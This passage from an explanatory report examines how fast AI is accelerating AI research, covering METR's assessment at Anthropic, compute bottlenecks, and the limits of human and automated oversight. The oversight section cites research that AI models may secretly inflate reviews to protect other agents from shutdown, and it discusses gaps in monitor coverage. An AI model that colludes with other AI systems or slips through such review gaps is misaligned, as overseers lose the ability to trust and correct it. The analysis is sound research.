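Whether a threefold cut is right depends on how well researchers can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this using data on four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute, then looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to staff.

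Two analyses of the same data give opposite results. The first measures compute in units of calculation and finds an elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute of 2.58. At that value, the two are good substitutes, and a shortage of compute would not stop an explosion. The second measures compute by how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, and finds a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

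The answers differ because calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, while large experiments became more expensive. Companies bought far more calculations per employee, as we would expect if calculations could replace labor. Experiments with the largest models became more expensive because those models grew faster than calculations got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they needed them.

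Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments the other 90%. A different ratio would not by itself bias the result unless it also changed over time. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, which put it just below the value of 1 that separates substitutes from complements.

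How much compute limits software progress depends on how far σ is below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold, so compute would stop the runaway only once a year's worth of progress took about 12 days.

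### Whether small experiments are enough

The dispute over compute is about whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. If they can, better software eases the compute shortage, because they can run more experiments of the same size on the same chips. If every useful test has to be near the size of the largest models, better software helps less, because it improves the experiments and the leading models equally, and a company can still run only the same number of full-size tests.

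There is evidence for both views. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already use very small training runs to predict how much a larger one will improve. But some methods bring large gains only when training compute is high. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings fairly small gains when compute is low. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that progress in the main phase of training was 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

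They also suggest a less worrying reason for that gap. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had little incentive to look for methods that suit small models. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers might find such methods, which would make past progress a poor guide to future progress.

Better data could largely settle which bottlenecks would hold. The cleanest test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI agents instead of human teams. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask their managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. If doubling the researchers alone sped up progress almost as much as doubling both, compute would not be the main limit. Ho and Whitfill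 also propose testing whether new methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few organisations could finish that experiment, because its last step needs as much compute as training a leading model.

Companies could also publish how much compute they spend on experiments of each size and how this has changed over time. These figures would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's data.

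### The length of a training run

A training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this would slow an automated software loop, but they calculated that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, the third 2.6 months, and the ninth about two weeks. A company that had to train a new model from scratch for each doubling could not keep up after the first two, because the third would take less time than a three-month training run.

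Developers can avoid some long training runs. They can improve the same model repeatedly with further training, which takes much less time than training a new one. They can also use more efficient methods to shorten the run. If efficiency rises eightfold, a model that took 12 weeks to train takes a week and a half. The company then gets a model about as good as the old one sooner, instead of waiting the full 12 weeks for a much better one. Nobody knows how much progress developers could make with short runs and further training before they needed another long run.

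### Training data outside mathematics and code

Language models learned mostly from internet text and from examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. The examples also become less useful once a system is better than the experts who write them.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found another source of training data. The system tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the system learns from the attempts that succeed. Much of AI research suits this method, because an agent can change training code, run it and measure the result. In biology, checking an answer may require an experiment that takes weeks, costs a lot and gives an unclear result.

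Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that concludes that most improved methods get more out of the same data, so data would not become a bottleneck. They also cite an essay that attributes most software progress to better data. Even if the essay is right, the loop might continue. Filtering bad text out of a collection helps only once, but AI systems can also write new problems and build simulated environments for other systems to practise in.

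A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to make an explosion uneven than to prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow abilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad ones, which matter to the economy but don't feed back into the loop. AI could then improve quickly at programming, mathematics and some computational chemistry, but slowly at work whose results are hard to check. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though a narrow system might discover how to learn from few examples and quickly become broad.

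If bottlenecks hold in some kinds of work, people would keep their advantage there for longer, which would help with control. But an AI system that is far better than people at writing software, and no better at much else, could still be very hard to contain.

### Chips, memory and electricity

The supply of AI chips matters most if the software loop needs more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would grow more than fivefold over the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation. This is far less than the 500-fold gain in software, but a real software loop would still have a growing stock of chips, whereas the models assume a fixed one.

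The supply of AI chips can't grow at short notice, however capable the software becomes, because new chip factories take years to build. The chips also need fast memory, almost all of which comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A memory shortage delays finished AI chips even when the processors are ready. New data centres also need a connection to the grid, and large power plants and transmission lines take years to plan and build.

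Local opposition adds to the delay. In the United States, it led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*. Projects worth $85 billion have fallen through in three years. Money may also become a limit. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and no economy can pay for that indefinitely unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

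All of this slows the arrival of new chips but leaves existing ones running. Cancelling a data centre would have no effect for a year or more on a software loop that runs on chips the company already owns, but a loop that needs a steady supply of larger experiments would slow to the pace at which data centres are built.

### A century in a decade or a normal technology

Faster AI research does not necessarily mean faster change in the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade by multiplying the amount of research. They expect progress to be uneven across fields, since some depend on slow experiments and on equipment that has to be built.

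Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate advances in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. Adoption can only go as fast as people and organisations change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange whole buildings and retrain workers.

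So far, the figures for the wider economy fit their view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Even a tenfold rise in AI capabilities would do little for a firm that has not yet changed how it works.

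The usual reply is that AI companies can run the software loop without waiting for any of these firms. They can use a new system for their own research as soon as it works, without finding customers or asking a regulator. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, so the low starting point explains part of the growth. But the pace is still very different from the one in the survey.

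The reply is right as long as the company has enough compute. After that, outside adoption matters, because customers help pay for chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year but investors still finance most of their spending. If adoption disappointed those investors, the companies would have to buy fewer chips. This would probably take years to slow research, but an intelligence explosion might take only one or two years.

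Slow adoption also does less for safety than it might seem. A cyberattack needs only one user who has adopted the technology, while defence requires thousands of organisations to update their systems. Chan and colleagues mention this friction for defenders even in computer security, where AI could in principle help both sides equally. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change in organisations such as courts, ministries and regulators. If they are right, people have more time before AI transforms the economy, but the institutions that would have to respond to an intelligence explosion inside a company are also slow.

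Physical products are the clearest case of a lasting delay. An AI system might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to test it on patients and wait for the results. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far more capable than people might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation take time. This is a serious objection to the idea of a century of technological progress in a decade, but a much weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, which could happen without new drugs.

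### How long each bottleneck might last

Ordered roughly by the delay they could cause, the bottlenecks look like this:

| Bottleneck | Possible delay | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption by firms and institutions | Years to decades | Effects on the economy; AI progress only later, through lost income |
| Laboratory trials and physical production | Years for each product | Effects in medicine, materials and manufacturing |
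| New factories and power supply | Several years for a large expansion | The hardware loop, and the software loop if it needs more compute |
| Compute for experiments | None if researchers can replace it; otherwise until enough new chips arrive | AI progress |
| Training data where answers are hard to check | Unknown, possibly years | The range of AI abilities, and so their effects |
| Long training runs | About three months per new model, less for refinements | AI progress |
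| Diminishing returns | No set delay; they end the acceleration if r falls below 1 | AI progress |

The ranking of compute for experiments is the least certain. It could prevent a software explosion altogether or hardly matter, and 27 observations from four companies are too few to show which. Diminishing returns rank last because they cause no fixed delay, although they too could end the acceleration on their own.

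The two longest delays mainly hold back AI's effects on the world, while the delays that directly affect AI research are either short or poorly measured. The economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks on AI progress overwhelming. In a 2026 research note for METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, they write that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". If that happened while adoption stayed slow, a company could have systems several years ahead of anything the public had used, and most people would have had little warning from changes in their own work.

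## Company records and controlled tests: how much AI already speeds up AI research

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the fullest public account of the feedback loop inside an AI company. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, and that AI was probably the main reason.

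### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed the company's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

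The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests (benchmarks) into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty, because other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. A figure of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. METR thinks the true figure is around 2, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

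When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores could be the better guide to real ability. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right.

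Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress apart from one jump, when Claude Mythos appeared. Outsiders who track only released products would therefore have noticed the acceleration late, or not at all.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

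Comparing two periods cannot show whether the pace is still rising. Research that jumped to double speed in October 2025 and stayed there would give about the same figure as research that sped up a little every month, but only the second would be a runaway process.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts.

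Readers can therefore check some of METR's conclusions better than others. METR gives an interval and a list of alternatives for its figure of 1.9, but its reasons for crediting 80% of the acceleration to AI are mostly secret. Lorica reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on whether the loop would stall early, but the details behind it are mostly secret too.

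There are reasons both to extend that trust and to limit it. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

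The assessment also showed that Anthropic's private account differed from its public one. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, and added that the company's overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. The public statement was defensible, but it suggested a smaller speedup than the private version did. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

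### What the companies report themselves

Companies also publish figures on how much of the research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the share of AI research and development that AI performs as one of its three measures. In March 2026, Claude completed 1% of this work with only high-level human supervision. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the share was 26% by August.

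If the automated 26% of the work took no time and people did the other 74% at the old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if the automated tasks rarely delayed other work.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

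These success rates depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. Researchers may hold back tasks they expect an agent to fail, which inflates the rate. As they come to trust the agents, they may hand over harder tasks, and the rate could then stay flat while the agents improve. Comparing tasks of similar length partly corrects for this, so the doubling between March and October probably reflects real improvement.

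Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though a Claude model judged which sessions counted as successes. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This would normally take two to three days.

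### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per person per day to the company's codebase as they had before 2025. Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code in May. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

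Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies about research. Kwa (2026) starts from the fact that coding is only part of the job. Researchers also think, read, talk to colleagues and interpret results. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and that code and other work combine according to the Cobb-Douglas formula:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

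If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.

The answer barely changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other than this formula assumes. Kwa supposes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. When AI makes coding faster, they can either write much more code or use the time saved for something else, and the eightfold rise limits the possible combinations. His equations give these results for three values of the elasticity of substitution (σ), here between coding and the rest of the job:

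| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If coding and other research work are complements, coding is extremely fast, but researchers do little of it and spend the time saved on other work. If they are substitutes, coding is not as fast but takes up most of the day.

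The calculation fails if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, even if coding took no time, researchers could only double their other work, so they would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's staff write eight times as much, so Kwa concludes that the proportions can't be fixed. Another possible explanation is that much of the new code adds little to research.

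He takes that possibility seriously. In an earlier METR experiment, open-source programmers could use AI on some randomly chosen tasks but not on others. The ten who completed both kinds wrote, on average, somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as long for the same function, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the gain in research output is about 2.1 times. Researchers also use AI for tasks they would never have bothered to do by hand, which the economist Tom Cunningham calls "Cadillac tasks".

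Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting them as four years of progress would overstate the speedup.

Kwa's best guess is that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with how much he infers from one number. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that AI-written code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code and, by the same formula, make researchers about 1.6 times as productive.

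More productive researchers still need compute for their experiments, so research speeds up by less than the gain in labour. To estimate the speed-up, Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which raises the gain in labour to the power 0.55. A 2.8-fold gain in labour then speeds up research 1.8-fold, and a 2.5-fold gain speeds it up about 1.7-fold, so on these assumptions researchers who produce eight times as much code make less than twice as much progress.

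### Working backwards from a doubling

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study, makes the reverse calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra asks how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress.

AI progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute still grows at the old rate, software must improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If software used to contribute two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

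She then assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally in improving software, so the labour gain needed is the square of the software gain, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour gain has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

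The result depends heavily on METR's estimate. If the same steps start from the all-developer figure of 1.4, credit AI with 80% of the acceleration, and assume software contributed half of past progress, they give a labour gain of about 2.7 before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. That is close to Kwa's figure. Some of the gap between 2.5 and 10 may also reflect a real rise in productivity, since Kwa used spring data and Cotra wrote in November. But the public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic's researchers have become three times as productive or ten times.

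### How METR measures time horizons

Company records show how AI affects real work, but too many things change at once for anyone to isolate its contribution. Controlled tests allow a cleaner comparison because they give people and AI systems the same tasks.

To measure a time horizon, METR pays people with relevant skills to do a large set of tasks and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to how long a task takes people. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The system itself may finish much faster or slower than a person.

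*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold each year. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2024, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes.

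The time-horizon doubling time fell from seven months to about four. A further fall from 4 to 3.6 months would be a speed-up of only about 1.11 times, far less than the 1.9 times on Anthropic's index. The two measures use different tasks and cover different periods, so this difference does not refute the claim that the pace of progress doubled after October 2025, but time horizons do not clearly confirm it either.

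An agent that succeeds half the time can be too unreliable to be useful. If a project needs ten steps and the agent has an even chance at each, it gets through all ten about once in a thousand attempts. But if a program can check the result of each step, the agent can try again when it fails. Five independent attempts at a step give a 97% chance that at least one works. A 50% time horizon is therefore much more useful in work where checking is automatic, such as making code run faster, than in work where someone has to judge the result.

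The tests are also becoming harder to build. Earlier in 2026, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take people at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tests could measure. To test models on longer tasks, METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on a single task.

### Agents that do research

AI systems already far outperform people at some well-defined parts of research. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026.

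Anthropic also tested agents on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may one day face a similar problem with systems more capable than themselves. The experiment measured how well the strong model performed after learning from the weak one. Expected scores ranged from what the weak model could achieve alone to what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers.

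Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between those scores, while Claude agents closed 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment themselves, and shared findings with other agents working in parallel.

The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers, and used about $18,000 of compute. That is about $22 an hour, so a company with enough chips could repeat the effort on many problems at once. The more serious caveats are that the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size companies use, and that people chose the problem and decided how to score the results.

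Agents did much worse in a July 2026 study that gave them the research questions of unpublished papers for NeurIPS 2026, one of the main AI conferences. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers from them. The agents failed at choosing and revising hypotheses.

Scoring is one likely reason for the contrast. In the supervision experiment, the agents could measure how much of the gap each idea closed, so a poor choice of hypothesis wasted only some time and compute. Most research questions have no such score. A researcher has to decide whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong, the experiment was badly designed or the question needs changing.

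METR's latest tests support the same conclusion. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whether research judgement would hold up the loop

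If AI can carry out experiments but not choose them well, its poor research judgement may keep it from developing better AI without human help. Anthropic agrees that Claude is still weakest at choosing goals, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends, but gives two reasons why this might not slow progress much.

Its first reason is that AI rarely advances through great insights. Ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that kind of work.

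When labour is plentiful but compute is scarce, judgement about which experiments to run becomes more valuable. When researchers took a week to code an experiment, coding limited how many ideas they could test. Agents can now code hundreds of experiments, but the company may have enough chips to run only a few. Choosing the right few then makes a large difference, and a system that chooses badly wastes compute, which it can't increase by copying itself. A shortage of both judgement and compute could therefore slow research more than a shortage of either alone.

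Research could still speed up a lot even if setting its direction never gets faster. Anthropic estimates that setting the direction is less than a tenth of the work. If it takes 5% of the time and everything else becomes instant, research could go 20 times as fast.

Anthropic's second reason is that judgement may improve like other abilities. The company collected 129 cases in which one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took an unhelpful detour. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared their suggestions with what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, made the better choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

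The improvement between models is more informative than the comparison with people, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, which made the researcher easier to beat than usual. The test also covered only the next step in an investigation that a person had already chosen. Deciding what a laboratory should work on for the next year requires planning further ahead, and nobody can check that choice for months.

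### Checkable tasks, staff estimates and company interests

The tests and the benchmark index both contain many tasks with checkable answers. This is a weakness because developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, so models improve fastest on the work that is easiest to test. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, and those three rely mainly on programming and mathematics. The fourth, a machine-learning test without outside tools, showed no acceleration, but there were too few early results to rule it out.

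Programs can check much of AI research automatically, which weakens this objection. The objection still casts doubt on the step from faster work on well-defined problems to full automation, because tests have found AI weakest at the parts of research that are hard to check.

Staff estimates deserve much less weight. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would help Anthropic as much as letting every technical employee, without AI, work four hours for each hour that passed, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood considers a gain that large very unlikely, and Anthropic also expects the true figure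 to be somewhat lower than its staff reported.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's experiment with open-source programmers, the participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They had little experience with the tools, unlike Anthropic's staff, and the models were much weaker than today's. Still, METR (2026) concluded in a review of an earlier Anthropic report that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. The informal twelvefold estimate in Cotra's article has the same problem, so its agreement with her calculation adds little support.

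Commercial interest is harder to weigh because it can give a company reason to report either a high or a low figure. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, and a company whose products speed up their own development looks valuable to investors. But a high figure can also bring stricter safety duties and more pressure from governments. The August statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research was a lower estimate than one would expect from a company trying to impress investors. OpenAI also published a 25% success rate on one kind of coding, which would do little to promote its products.

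Evidence from outside the companies is therefore important, even with its redactions. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team found more acceleration than it expected, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Researchers who revise their predictions are less likely to have found only what they were looking for.

### A partly closed loop

The feedback loop would be fully closed if AI systems could choose the research, carry it out, judge the results and build their successors without people, and open if better systems had no effect on the pace of AI research. At Anthropic the loop is partly closed. Research there has sped up substantially, probably mostly because of AI, but people still set the direction, and METR found no important part of model training in which AI makes highly significant contributions on its own. OpenAI's figures are also consistent with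 a partly closed loop, although no outside group has published a comparable study of that company.

Whether a fully closed loop would run away is a separate question. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence about the first stage, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labour.

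Compute could become a bottleneck in the second stage. Progress sped up although training compute grew no faster than before, so extra labour helped even without a matching increase in compute. Davidson takes this as evidence against the strictest bottleneck theories, in which faster growth in labour alone makes almost no difference. The speed-up also counts against the lower of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, under which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. But a compute shortage could still slow progress later, once labour has grown much further, and Davidson always considered that the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument.

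He raises his estimate of the third stage only a little. Some of the recent gains came because methods such as reinforcement learning let the same research effort produce more progress than he had expected. But if AI labour caused most of the acceleration, this effect explains only a small part of it. Overall, he has become much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He adds that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he doubts that society could handle that.

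## Experiments on oversight: how much of a faster system's work people can check

Anthropic's staff now produce eight times as much code per person as they did before 2025, and people at the company are still responsible for it. If reviewers used to read all the code, and their hours and reading speed haven't changed, they can now read 12.5% of it. If output then doubled every four months, they would be reading less than 2% a year later.

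Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. That would slow the software loop and give people more time, but only if the company waited for its reviewers instead of hurrying ahead with a smaller share of the code reviewed.

Reviewing agents one at a time is even less practical. According to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A person who spent one minute on each would need 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks, to review them all once. Automated monitors therefore check the agents' actions before those actions take effect.

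### Sampling, better tools and AI reviewers

Reviewers who can't read everything can read a random sample, which works well for common faults. If they read one change in eight and spot every fault they read, they have a 93% chance of finding at least one of twenty faulty changes. But they would miss a single disastrous change seven times out of eight.

Reviewers can improve those odds by reading the riskiest work first. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that people make the final call on the few decisions and leave the many individual changes to mechanical checks. This requires sorting the decisions from the changes. If software does the sorting, people never see a decision that it misclassifies as a routine change.

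Better tools, such as automated tests and summaries, let each reviewer cover more work. But a reviewer who reads a summary doesn't see the work itself, and a test finds only the kinds of fault its designer thought of. The gain in coverage is also temporary if output keeps growing. A tool that made reviewers eight times as fast would restore full coverage today, but after output doubled three more times, they could again check only one eighth of it.

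Of these remedies, only AI review can grow along with the output. Anthropic already has Claude review proposed changes to its codebase. The company estimated that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Very good engineers had missed these bugs, so the review would have helped, but it would still have missed about two thirds of them.

Using AI reviewers makes the checks less independent. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 20% do, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, may be closer to the second case.

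AI reviewers may also be biased in favour of other AI systems. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested seven leading models. The results suggest that an AI manager may inflate another agent's review if it thinks a poor review could get that agent shut down.

### How people supervise machines

All of this assumes that people judge well what they do see. Psychologists have found that people who work with an automated aid often stop checking for themselves, which is called automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some of them had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it noticed the problem about 59% of the time, compared with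 97% for those without an aid. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, about two thirds followed it anyway.

Experienced people are better at catching a system's errors, but they still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group rated 20% correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

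Both experiments used more wrong advice than a good system would give, so they don't show how often people make such mistakes at work. But rarer errors may be even harder to catch, because a reviewer who has approved a thousand correct results in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that they often depend on abilities people lack, such as reliably recognising when to overrule the algorithm. He also argued that these policies can do harm, because a human in the loop makes a faulty system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Green wants agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

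The same problem makes company records hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often. Claude has certainly improved, but staff would also step in less often if they had become less watchful. The company could separate the two explanations by planting known errors in the work and counting how many its reviewers catch, as airport security services do with images of weapons.

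Reviewers could lose skill as well as attention. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research themselves, they may lose the opportunities and expertise to find problems. People would then be more likely to miss the warning signs or dispute them (premise 4) as automation spreads, even if nobody hid anything.

### Weaker judges and stronger systems

In an intelligence explosion, overseers would also have to judge systems more capable than themselves. AI researchers call attempts to make this possible scalable oversight. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60%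 without one.

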